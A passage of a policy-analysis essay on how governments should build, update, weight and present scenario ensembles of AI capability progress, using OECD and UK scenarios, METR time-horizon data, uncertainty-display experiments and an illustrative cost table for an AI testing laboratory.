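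More measurements would help, but not in proportion to their number, because they share tasks and therefore errors. Under the OECD's rules, Progress Slows falls a full doubling behind Progress Continues in early 2028, and Progress Accelerates gets a full doubling ahead a few months later. An official planning a laboratory that opens in 2030 would probably have signed the contracts by then. The test suite also became unreliable at 16 hours, 2.2 doublings above GPT-5, where the three faster paths have barely separated. METR's November suite has longer tasks, but its results can update the old weights only if METR also tests older models on it, as it did with 14 models in January.

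Re-weighting fails when the data fall outside the ensemble's range, because Bayes' rule only compares the members with each other. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1.75 doublings above GPT-5 when all four paths were at 0.57. The four likelihoods are therefore equal, and the weights stay at 25% each. The result can be worse once the paths have separated. If METR measured 3.0 doublings after 12 months, Progress Accelerates would receive 51% of the weight despite being 1.2 doublings too low. An official who saw only the weights would think that re-weighting had identified the best member.

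A partial solution is to reserve some weight for "none of these" from the start. Suppose the user gives this option 10%, spread widely around Progress Continues with a standard deviation of two doublings. The same measurement of 3.0 would raise its share to 46%. That increase is a useful warning, but somebody still has to write a new member, because "none of these" doesn't describe a future in which anyone could test the laboratory plan.

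Users also re-weight informally. According to a case study in the second UK edition, the Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which effectively gave the slowest trajectory a weight of zero. This choice was sensible because the department mainly wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI. But keeping a weight of zero is risky, because updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it. If progress slows after 2028, the department would have to notice for itself that a scenario it had discarded was coming true.

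### Reasons to keep the members fixed

Continuous revision would avoid most of these problems, but a fixed ensemble has advantages that a government might reasonably value more.

The first benefit of a fixed set is a common baseline. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared starting point for planning across government, and 13 departments and public bodies took part in its workshops. If the scenarios changed every month, the Treasury might estimate tax revenue from the March version while the education department planned courses from the June version. Their plans could then conflict only because they were written at different times. With a fixed set, departments at least share the same errors, and a later correction can reach all of them together.

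Others can also audit an ensemble whose members stay fixed. Anyone can compare the OECD's paths with METR's data because Hobbs and colleagues published a starting value, a doubling time and a cutoff, and have not changed them. If they had quietly raised the paths after Opus 4.6, their forecast would look better today, but nobody could learn from the error.

A third reason is that new evidence may be wrong. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected its curve-fitting error 11 days later. An editor who rewrote the scenarios in the last week of February would have had to rewrite them again in March.

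The office also tries to make its scenarios last by describing what people will still do better than AI in 2030, instead of following individual models. This helps somewhat, because human ability is a steadier reference point than "today's systems", but it did not keep the sentence about novel insights from going out of date.

Even so, an ensemble should be replaced once the data have left its range, because people will soon stop using a shared baseline they all know to be wrong. The best compromise is probably to keep each edition fixed and replace it on a schedule, or earlier if something important happens. This requires a way to decide what counts as important.

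### Signposts, expiry dates and old editions

A signpost is an observation, chosen in advance, that would make one member of the ensemble more or less likely. The UK office recommends the idea and, in its guide, tells users to ask how they would know which future they are moving towards and what they would need to monitor. It leaves the answers to each department, so the 13 bodies may all monitor different things, which would weaken the common baseline.

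A useful signpost has a threshold, a named source and a consequence. For the OECD set, one rule might be to retire Progress Stalls once METR's estimate for any public model exceeds twice GPT-5's horizon on the same suite. On the new suite, Opus 4.6 would have triggered this rule in February 2026. On the old suite, Opus 4.5 would have triggered it in December 2025, even though the interval around its estimate ran from 1.8 to 21 hours. A stricter rule could require the bottom of the interval to pass the threshold. Opus 4.6 would not have triggered that rule, because its lower limit was 5 hours and the threshold was 7.1. The looser rule will sometimes retire a scenario by mistake, and the stricter one will keep some scenarios too long. For a laboratory that would be useless in a stall, retiring that scenario too early is the more expensive error, so the ministry should prefer the stricter rule.

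Time horizons are a poor way to choose between the three faster OECD paths, because the paths stay close together until 2028. The causes of a slowdown might become visible earlier. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train models to reason, which had been growing about tenfold a year, would hit a limit in 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year. They also expect electricity supply to start limiting the largest training runs around 2030. A ministry that tracked chip deliveries, data centre construction and investment would see a shortage coming before it affected METR's results. Other causes, such as the 2028 market correction in Slow Burn and the conflict that disrupts chip supplies in Open Frontier, are unlikely to be visible two years ahead.

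Expiry dates protect users who don't follow AI closely enough to watch for signposts. An editor could set the date by deciding how much the leading systems can improve before the starting point becomes misleading. If the limit is two doublings, the OECD set would expire in December 2026 at the seven-month pace, 14 months after its cutoff. At METR's 131-day pace it would have expired in the summer of 2026, and at the 89-day pace METR found for models since 2024, in April, barely two months after publication. The disagreement between these paces is a good reason to choose an early date. Expiry could mean that the set stays available but nobody should base a new decision on it until someone has compared it with current measurements. The first UK edition contained only a warning that parts of it might "soon become dated", so readers had to judge for themselves when it was out of date.

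When a new edition appears, the old one should stay available beside it, with an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, did this in December 2025, when it announced a revised forecasting model and kept the original scenario online. The group wrote that the new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it forecast that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime.

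Less than a year later, the older forecast was relevant again. According to thezvi, METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Naam, using data on real work at OpenAI, considers AI 2027 far too fast. Nobody has settled which edition will turn out closer, but people can still use both texts to argue about it. If the group had replaced the first forecast with the second, a reader in November 2026 would have found only the slower one.

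## Showing the uncertainty to decision-makers, with or without probabilities

An official can misread an ensemble even if its evidence is only a month old. A reader might take from it a range, a central estimate, an explanation of why the members differ, or a probability.

Decision-makers can easily mistake the range of forecasts for the limits of what could happen. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, cite studies in which people who saw separate forecasts made this mistake. An official who reads an AI ensemble this way will not plan for progress slower than the slowest forecast or faster than the fastest.

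Readers also use different methods to get a single estimate from several forecasts. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one forecast. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. With the official's four illustrative forecasts of 40, 160, 2,000 and 20,000 hours, readers who average by eye on a logarithmic chart will expect about 700 hours, while those who pick one forecast could expect any of the four.

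Explanations can mislead because each usually describes only one way to reach an outcome that could have several causes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI science for governments, lists several possible causes in its version of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing power and a large drop in investment. An official who remembers only the drop in investment may rule out a stall as long as investment stays high.

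Whether to give readers a probability is more controversial, because they may infer one anyway.

### The argument over climate scenarios

The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the path of AI is too uncertain for that. In 2001, climate scientists also disagreed about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The year before, the IPCC had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature*. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, defended the decision in the same journal.

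Schneider starts from the idea that the seriousness of a risk depends on its probability as well as its consequences. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, for example, needs some idea of how likely the highest emissions are. If the experts don't provide a probability, users have to supply their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. Users generally know less about emissions than the experts, so even a rough expert estimate would be an improvement.

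Grübler and Nakićenović argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and observed frequencies, but the society of 2100 will exist only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. A probability for an emissions scenario would therefore be an expert's opinion that looks like a measurement, and it could lead users to dismiss the remaining uncertainty.

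Recent experiments support Schneider's claim that users supply their own weights, but not that the weights are always equal. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, asked people to manage a Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru. Each night, they could send blankets for $1,000 or risk losing $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so sending blankets was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Participants saw several forecasts and had no reason to trust one more than another. When the forecasts were evenly spread, participants gave the worst one more weight than the best. When most forecasts clustered near one end, participants relied mainly on that cluster and tended to discount the outlier.

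An editor who writes three slow AI futures and one fast one could therefore unintentionally lead readers to dismiss the fast one. In the experiments by Padilla and colleagues, people who averaged by eye gave the forecasts roughly equal weight, while those who picked one forecast gave it all the weight. When a report withholds probabilities, readers weight the forecasts by habits like these.

Equal weighting doesn't give a single answer either, because the chance of a take-off depends on whether an official gives equal weight to the UK set's five stories or to its three levels of capability. Sarma and colleagues list this sensitivity to the number of forecasts among the standard objections to equal weights. Another objection is that averaging forecasts hides the difference between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty about which forecast to believe.

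The objection that probabilities can be misused is stronger than the objection that they have no clear meaning for one-off events. A probability can express how strongly someone believes something, and anyone can check a forecaster's beliefs across many questions even if each event happens only once. For AI forecasts to 2030, this check is useful only if skill on questions that resolve within months carries over to longer periods, which nobody has shown. AI progress also depends on human choices, which is a good reason to state what a probability assumes. A forecaster could give one probability of rapid progress if governments add no new restrictions on chips and another if they do.

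The worry about false authority is justified, but giving a range of probabilities would reduce the risk. The laboratory precaution, for example, is worth buying only if the chance of a take-off is above 20%. If several forecasters put that chance between 2% and 10%, the ministry can skip the precaution without knowing which of them is right. The ministry would need more than the forecasts to decide if they ranged from 5% to 50%. It seems better to publish such a range, with the forecasters' names, than to leave each reader to guess.

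### What the OECD's experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues report, in a short chapter after the scenarios, that their nine interviewees' expectations matched the two middle scenarios. Their executive summary mentions only that the experts agreed that no scenario could be ruled out and had little confidence in their predictions. An official who reads only the summary will see four scenarios with no indication of which ones the experts expected.

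Withholding weights therefore partly hid what the experts thought. Hobbs and colleagues could not have calculated probabilities from the interviews, because none of the eight questions asked for any. But they could have put the finding in the summary and reported how many of the nine experts expected each scenario, without claiming to know more than they had learned from the interviews.

The omission may not have done much harm. METR's central estimates in the following months were above all four OECD paths, so an official who had given extra weight to Progress Slows in February 2026 would have underestimated progress, at least for the first year. Expert expectations are sometimes poor evidence about the future. Even so, readers can later see that the experts were too cautious, and adjust, only if someone reports what the experts expected.

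### A set with stated probabilities

*Preparing for the Age of AI* is an online guide for European decision-makers from the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit. The latest version, reviewed in August 2026, gives three projections for the following 36 months: a plateau (5%), continued pace (50%) and accelerated pace (45%). They differ only in the speed of technical progress, and the guide treats policy and adoption as consequences of it, which avoids part of the objection about human choices. The institute calls the projections mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so it makes sense for their probabilities to add up to 100%.

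To reach these figures, the institute tracks four technical drivers of progress, including whether new AI architectures emerge and how well AI agents work on their own. Each driver has signals such as benchmark scores and company spending. AI tools collect the news, and human experts review the readings. The guide describes whether different kinds of evidence should raise or lower the probabilities, but the institute still sets the final figures by judgement.

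The guide then uses the probabilities to sort 33 policy measures. It marks 20, such as training people in AI skills, as worth doing under any projection. Eight are tagged 95% because they apply if progress does not plateau, and five are tagged 45% because they apply only if progress accelerates. Emergency tax measures are in the 45% group, so a finance ministry can see that the institute considers the need for them a serious possibility, which it could not learn from the OECD or UK sets.

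The tags are easy to misread, though. The guide attaches 95% to preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks, but that figure is the chance that AI progress continues or speeds up. A ministry deciding how much to spend would also need to know how likely the attacks are and how likely the defences are to work.

It may also be hard to tell in 2029 which projection came true. The institute expects one of them to "most closely describe" what happens, but people could disagree about which one does. One marker for the plateau is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, stagnate below 50%, but the latest score in the guide is already 84.6%. If progress stopped tomorrow, this marker would be wrong even though the main description of the plateau would fit. People can check a probability only if they agree on what counts as the event, so the guide would be more useful if it set exact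 boundaries between the projections on one measured quantity.

The 5% is also not a probability for the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, because the institute's plateau starts from 2026 models, whereas the OECD's stall starts from 2025 models and allows only one more doubling of the time horizon.

### Scenarios and forecasts in one report

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives numerical forecasts alongside the OECD's four scenarios, which it does not weight by likelihood. It compares each scenario to the history of another technology. In Progress Stalls, AI resembles passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960. The other three scenarios resemble antibiotic discovery, which slowed after a golden era; computing power on chips, which grew steadily for a long time; and DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020. These comparisons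 make the scenarios easier to remember, but they may also make all four seem equally likely, since each pattern has occurred in some technology.

The same chapter gives results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The mathematics forecast looks cautious now that AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

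Bengio and colleagues do not connect these numbers to the scenarios. They write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely", but do not report what the OECD's interviewees expected. They also do not explain what a FrontierMath score of 75% would imply about which scenario is coming true.

Another forecast in the chapter comes closer to a weight for the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with good records. Under the scenario's growth rule, the time horizon doubles about 9.5 times between mid-2028 and mid-2030, compared with 3.4 at a steady pace. That is 2.8 times as fast, close to the threefold speed-up in the study.

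A range of 8% to 20% would therefore have been a reasonable initial weight for the Progress Accelerates scenario in February 2026. The study's question was about AI progress in general, so it matches the scenario only loosely, and METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic would probably raise both figures. Still, readers could have learned from one sentence beside the scenario that forecasters considered something like it unlikely but far from negligible.

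The chapter also uses similar words for different levels of capability. It projects that by 2030, if progress continues at its current pace, AI systems will complete software tasks that take people several days. In the Progress Continues scenario, they complete professional tasks that take people a month. The two may be compatible, because the first assumes an 80% success rate and the second doesn't give one, but few officials will work out that this could explain the difference.

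The scenarios' appearance in a second report should not count as independent support, because seven of the OECD's nine interviewees also worked on the safety report. Bengio chaired it, and the other six were senior advisers.

### Experiments with displays

Forecasters who state probabilities must also choose how to show them. Experiments have found large differences between displays, and the best one depends on the question the reader has to answer.

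Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested two kinds of hurricane map on 179 students. One showed the US National Hurricane Center's cone, which widens because the storm's path becomes less certain with time. The other showed individual possible tracks. Of the students who saw the cone, 70% agreed that it showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Readers might similarly mistake a widening band on a chart of AI progress for growth in AI's effects.

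The individual tracks caused a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage, and the correct answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. The estimated chance of a correct choice was 99.7% when a track crossed that rig, but 64% when a track crossed the other one. The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so a rig was not in more danger because one crossed it. A written AI scenario could have the same effect. If one of four accounts describes a cyberattack on hospitals, a health official may prepare for that attack and neglect a more likely one that none of the accounts mentions.

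Showing one possible outcome at a time can help people compare uncertain quantities. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, did this with an animation in which each frame was a random draw from the distribution. They divided 288 people into three groups and asked how often one quantity would be larger than another. The average error was 9 to 13 percentage points with the animation, compared with 35 to 63 points with error bars or violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. But the animation was worse for estimating the mean of a quantity that varied a lot, with an average error of 9.6 units against 2.1 for error bars.

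The laboratory's planners face this kind of comparison. They need to know how likely the 2030 time horizon is to exceed the longest task the laboratory can test, and both are uncertain. An animation could show this only if someone has stated a distribution to draw frames from. Cycling through the OECD's four scenarios would give each a quarter of the frames, and viewers might reasonably conclude that each had a 25% chance.

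Quantile dotplots also turn probabilities into things that people can count, but on a still image. A plot with 50 dots divides the distribution into 50 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so each dot stands for 2%. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. With the 50-dot plots, people earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted arrival time (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent. People did less well with written statements of probability, and their results depended on which probability the text mentioned.

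An AI forecast could use 20 dots on a scale of task length, with each dot standing for a 5% chance. If four dots lie beyond the longest task the laboratory can test, an official can see that the forecasters see a 20% chance that the laboratory will be inadequate. This is much easier than working it out from four stories.

Showing a single probability can also help. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people spent a virtual budget on salting roads and lost money if an untreated road froze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the predicted low temperature. They also trusted the forecast more, which is evidence against the worry that admitting uncertainty makes forecasters look incompetent.

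### Separate forecasts, a summary, or both

Yang and colleagues tested something closer to an ensemble of AI capability forecasts, using ten real forecasts of COVID-19 cases from different research teams. They asked 309 Americans to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. Some participants saw the ten forecasts, some saw a summary based on the forecasts' medians, and some saw both. Those who first saw only one display then saw the other.

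| First display | Average width of the participants' 95% intervals, in cases | Advised sending the child | Advised sending the child, after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Summary | 256 | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Both | 305 | 55.4% | 55.4% |

Two of the ten forecasts had unusually high upper limits, which probably explains why people who saw them gave wider intervals and more cautious advice. After everyone had seen both displays, the groups' intervals no longer differed significantly, but their advice hardly changed. First impressions seem to have affected people's advice for longer than their estimates. The evidence is modest because the first two groups had about 100 people each, and the initial difference in their advice could be due to chance.

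The participants also had trouble applying the forecasts. The friends had set a limit of 300 cases per 100,000 people. In the group that saw both displays from the start, 64% thought cases would probably exceed this limit, so at most 36% should have recommended school, but 55% did. The other groups made the same mistake to a lesser extent. This suggests that an AI capability forecast should show the decision threshold as well as the probabilities, and which action follows on each side of the threshold.

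Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default. For AI, that would mean publishing the written scenarios together with a combined distribution. In a second experiment, about flu vaccination, people who saw the forecasts sorted from narrowest to widest gave wider intervals than those who saw them in random order, but the difference disappeared once they had also seen the summary. Listing AI scenarios from slow to fast may influence readers in a similar way.

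There is little evidence about how officials respond to displays of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2007 in which flood experts who saw separate forecasts were more likely to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation. In their own experiment, separate forecasts made members of the public more cautious, so results from the public may not apply to professionals. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* surveyed a small group of people interested in using climate forecasts in organisations, but asked about preferences instead of testing decisions.

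### From many weather decisions to one AI decision

Some of these results depend on practice. Participants in the bus experiment saw a simulated arrival after each choice and could learn from it. With the best displays, their decisions improved by about 5 percentage points during the study, which equals the displays' entire advantage over a single predicted time. An official who decides once about a laboratory for 2030 gets no such feedback. The results of Hullman and colleagues are more encouraging, because the order in which people did the tasks did not affect their accuracy. The ability to read a good chart may therefore carry over to AI forecasts better than the ability to act on it.

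Forecasters can check a bus or weather forecast against thousands of past cases, but most of the uncertainty about AI in 2030 comes from a lack of knowledge. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found no systematic experimental work on how communicating this kind of uncertainty affects decisions. A dotplot looks equally precise for both kinds of forecast. A dotplot of AI forecasts should therefore name the forecasters and describe their past accuracy, though the experiments above do not establish whether readers would take that into account.

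A weather decision also repeats, so good and bad luck tend to even out. Suppose the chance of freezing is 30% on each of 18 nights. Sending blankets every night costs $18,000, while never sending them costs $27,000 on average. But on a single night, the manager who does nothing has a 70% chance of looking right the next morning. The official with one laboratory also faces a single decision, and may be criticized for a sensible precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. A government makes many decisions about AI, but luck will not even out across them in the same way, because a wrong forecast of capabilities would affect all of them at once.

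Showing uncertainty may also encourage delay. The 2019 review describes a hypothetical choice about a holiday, in which students who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book and were willing to pay a little to put off the decision. Waiting can be sensible when the result is due soon. For the laboratory, though, measurements will probably distinguish the OECD's three faster paths too late to justify waiting. Forecasters should therefore say when better evidence is likely to arrive and what the consequences of waiting for it would be.

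Ministries could give officials some of the practice that weather forecasting provides. Every few months, they could use a dotplot to make small decisions that depend on the next round of AI measurements, then compare their choices with the results. Officials would learn to read the display before they needed it for a large decision, and find out how often forecasts of AI are wrong over a few months.

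## Choosing a policy with a handful of futures

An official who reads an ensemble correctly still has to choose a policy. The choice depends on the official's decision rule, and often on which futures the editor included.

### Three ways to compare options

Suppose the science ministry can build an AI testing laboratory now, wait for a review in two years, or do nothing. Its analysts estimate the total cost of each option in the four OECD scenarios, including the harm from dangerous systems that nobody tested in time. The figures are invented and are in tens of millions of pounds.

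| Option | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Wait for the review | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |

The laboratory costs 3 to build, and extending it in a hurry costs another 2 if progress accelerates. Waiting costs nothing if progress stalls, because the review cancels the project. If progress accelerates, however, waiting means the laboratory opens too late to prevent much of the harm.

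Stress-testing means checking whether an option works in each future. If the ministry cannot absorb a cost above 6, building now passes in all four futures, waiting fails under acceleration, and doing nothing fails under both continued and accelerating progress. The test needs no probabilities, and it shows where a plan fails so that the ministry can start to repair it. But the result depends on the cost limit. If the limit were 4, building now would fail too, and if it were 10, waiting would pass in all four futures.

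Expected cost uses all the figures. If future *i* has probability *pᵢ* and option *a* costs *cᵢ*(*a*) in it, the expected cost is

$$\bar{c}(a)=\sum_i p_i\,c_i(a)$$

With a weight of 25% on each future, building now comes out slightly cheaper than waiting, at 3.5 against 3.75.

Minimax regret does without the weights. The regret of an option in some future is how much more it costs there than the best option for that future. If progress accelerates, the best option is to build now, at 5, so waiting has a regret of 5 and doing nothing a regret of 15. The rule takes each option's largest regret and selects the option for which it is smallest:

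$$a^{*}=\arg\min_a\;\max_i\left[c_i(a)-\min_b c_i(b)\right]$$

Building now wins again. Its largest regret is 3, the money it would waste in a stall.

### How the choice of members changes the answer

An editor could reverse this result without changing a single cost.

| Members | Lower average cost | Smaller largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Build (3.5 against 3.75) | Build (3 against 5) |
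| Without Accelerate | Wait (1.7 against 3.0) | Wait (1 against 3) |
| With a second stall | Wait (3.0 against 3.4) | Build (3 against 5) |
| Without Stall | Build (3.7 against 5.0) | Build (2 against 5) |

If the editor leaves out acceleration as too speculative, waiting is the best policy under both rules. If the editor adds a second stall scenario with a different cause but the same costs, waiting becomes the best policy on average. The second stall doesn't affect minimax regret, which depends only on the worst case. Minimax regret is therefore unaffected by duplicates, such as the UK set's pairs of scenarios with the same capability, but it depends entirely on which extreme scenarios the set includes.

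Stating probabilities also removes the effect of duplicates. If acceleration has probability *a* and the other three futures are equally likely, building now has the lower expected cost when *a* is above 4/19, or 21%. The pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report* put the chance of a comparable speed-up at 8% to 20%, so waiting would be better, though only narrowly at 20%. However, METR's measurements suggest that AI has probably already advanced beyond the Progress Stalls future. If the ministry gives that future a weight of zero, the threshold drops to 9%, and building now is better across almost the whole range. In this example, the ministry would do better to find out whether a stall is still possible than to argue about the exact chance of acceleration.

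Another weakness of minimax regret, which expected cost does not share, is that adding an option nobody wants can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes selling the laboratory's site, which would bring in 3 in a stall but cost 3, 10 and 25 in the other futures. The sale is a poor option, with a regret of 20 under acceleration. But it raises the best result in a stall to a gain of 3, which increases the regret of building now from 3 to 6. The largest regret of waiting is still 5, so the rule switches from building now to waiting.

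Whoever picks the members or the options can therefore decide the policy without meaning to. A ministry can check for this in a few minutes by removing each member in turn and reporting any removal that changes the choice. Removing Progress Continues leaves building and waiting tied on average cost. Only removing Progress Accelerates changes the winner under both rules, so that is the member the officials need to argue about.

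### The UK guidance

Backcasting is one of three exercises the Government Office for Science recommends for its five scenarios. A team agrees on the AI future it wants in 2030, then works backwards to plan the steps that lead there. The team separates what the UK controls from what it can only influence.

Backcasting treats a scenario as a goal, so the team needs to know whether it can reach that future, not how likely the future is. That makes backcasting more useful for adoption and jobs than for capability, which the UK can barely affect. Even Augmented Growth, the most attractive of the five scenarios for most departments, depends on other countries agreeing to common safety standards.

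To stress-test a policy, the office tells teams to take it through all five scenarios, asking what would help or hinder it in each, who would gain or lose, and what needs to start, stop or change today. The office also suggests giving priority to actions that are useful in more than one scenario. This is sensible when the scenarios are all different, but in the UK set an action suited to slow progress can easily be useful in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while an action that only makes sense after a take-off can be useful in just one scenario. A department that follows the suggestion mechanically will tend to neglect the take-off.

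The third exercise tests plans against shocks, which the office sorts into three kinds: the failure of a policy that people expected to work, a break in a trend they expected to continue, and an event they did not expect. In its example of a failed policy, government and the leading AI companies might agree on checks that every system must pass, then discover that nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. This matters for the laboratory because the cost table assumes that its tests work. If they didn't, building now under acceleration would cost 5 and still leave the full harm of 20. The option that looked safest would then cost 25, more than anything in the table, and nobody would discover this by varying only the speed of AI progress.

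None of the exercises gives a rule for choosing between a policy that works well in three scenarios and one that works tolerably in five. A department has to make that judgement itself, with or without numbers. Finding out whether stress-testing improves these judgements would require separate evidence.

### A health department without slow futures

The Department of Health and Social Care took high AI capability as given and left out the two slowest UK scenarios. According to its case study in the Government Office for Science report, the question for health and care was how the UK would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI. The department extended the other three scenarios further into the future and examined how each would affect the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check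 whether the results were credible.

There is a good case for this choice. The department cannot influence how fast AI companies progress, and the slowest trajectory already underestimates what AI can do in mathematics. Even in that trajectory, AI systems match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, so hospitals would still have to adapt a lot. Using only three futures also leaves more time to study each one's effect on nurses or care homes.

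When the department dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it lost the scenarios with lower AI adoption, as well as slow progress. It kept adoption as one of its open questions, yet the three remaining scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 out of 5 on adoption, while Slow Burn scores 1 and Open Frontier 3. The two dropped scenarios were also the only ones with explicit limits on AI in healthcare. Public opposition deters some uses there in Slow Burn, and cultural expectations do in Open Frontier. In two of the three remaining scenarios, AI has already transformed public services and improved people's access to healthcare.

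The same thing happened with dependence on suppliers. The department wanted to know whether adopting AI would build British capability or lock the health service into a few platforms. Open-weight models, which a hospital trust could run itself, are an obvious way to avoid lock-in, but they come close to the best closed models only in Open Frontier.

The omission also affects spending decisions. If the science ministry kept only the two fastest members in its cost table, building now would be cheapest in both and have no regret, so the ministry would not see that it might waste £30 million. A health department that plans only for capable, widely used AI could similarly overlook the risk of buying systems that patients refuse or staff rarely use.

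The department could have kept its assumption about capability and still covered this risk with a fourth scenario, in which excellent systems exist but patients, clinicians or courts resist them. It may have explored low adoption in its own versions of the three scenarios, but nothing in the originals would have prompted it to.

### Forecasting consequences on each path

A cost table needs an estimate of what happens in each future, which a forecast of AI capability does not provide. Forecasters can provide this estimate through conditional forecasts, which state what they expect to happen if a particular path is followed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used this method for the US economy.

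The three scenarios describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate one it handles almost all five-day jobs, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions cover only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how far regulation or habit would delay its use. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth, employment and inequality overall and in each scenario.

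The 69 economists assigned average probabilities of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Their median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

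The range around these medians is wide. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions for growth by 2030 under rapid progress, the 10th percentile was 1.2% and the 90th was 6.4%. Learning that progress will be rapid would raise the central forecast by 0.8 percentage points but still leave a range of more than five points. A finance ministry that puts one growth figure beside each capability scenario will look much better informed than it is.

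The method also separates two kinds of disagreement. A forecaster's overall expectation for an outcome *Y* combines the probability of each capability path *k* with the expected outcome on that path:

$$\mathrm{E}[Y]=\sum_k P(k)\,\mathrm{E}[Y\mid k]$$

Two economists may give different forecasts because they disagree about *P*(*k*), how fast AI will advance, or about E[*Y* | *k*], what AI of that kind would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that speed was the main source of disagreement, but Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views about the effects of highly capable AI.

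If they are right, a treasury would learn more by asking why economists expect such different effects from the same technology than by commissioning a better set of capability scenarios. The science ministry is different, because the length and difficulty of the tasks that AI can do directly determine what its laboratory must test. However, the finding comes from a small, self-selected group. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 in the final sample, perhaps because the survey took eight hours on average.

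Conditional forecasts should also stay useful for longer than the scenarios' probabilities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents would probably consider rapid progress more likely after what AI did later in 2026. But that need not change an economist's view of how rapid progress would affect employment. A user can update the probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts, provided that the scenarios' definitions stay the same.

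The ministry can apply the weights to its table by treating slow, moderate and rapid progress as its Slow, Continue and Accelerate columns. With the economists' probabilities, building now has an average cost of 3.3 and waiting 3.7. The superforecasters in the survey were more sceptical, putting 45.0% on slow progress and 12.6% on rapid. Their weights narrow the gap, with an average cost of 3.25 for building now and 3.41 for waiting. Waiting would have the lower average cost if more than about a third of their weight on slow progress belonged to a stall instead. The two sets of scenarios match only loosely, so a ministry should treat a gap this small as a tie.

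Karger and colleagues also asked respondents how six policies would change growth and employment, both overall and under rapid progress. Their answers are closer to the entries in a cost table, each of which depends on both a policy and a future. Of the economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an AI economy, 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% supported a job guarantee. A labour ministry could use the forecasts of policy effects to identify which of these policies are worthwhile only if progress is rapid.

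### Decisions with long lead times

The cost table also shows the most that better evidence could be worth to the ministry. If the ministry knew which path was coming before it had to decide, it would always choose the best option, and its average cost would be 2.25. A perfect forecast would therefore save only 1.25 compared with building now, and measurements will probably not distinguish between the OECD's faster paths in time.

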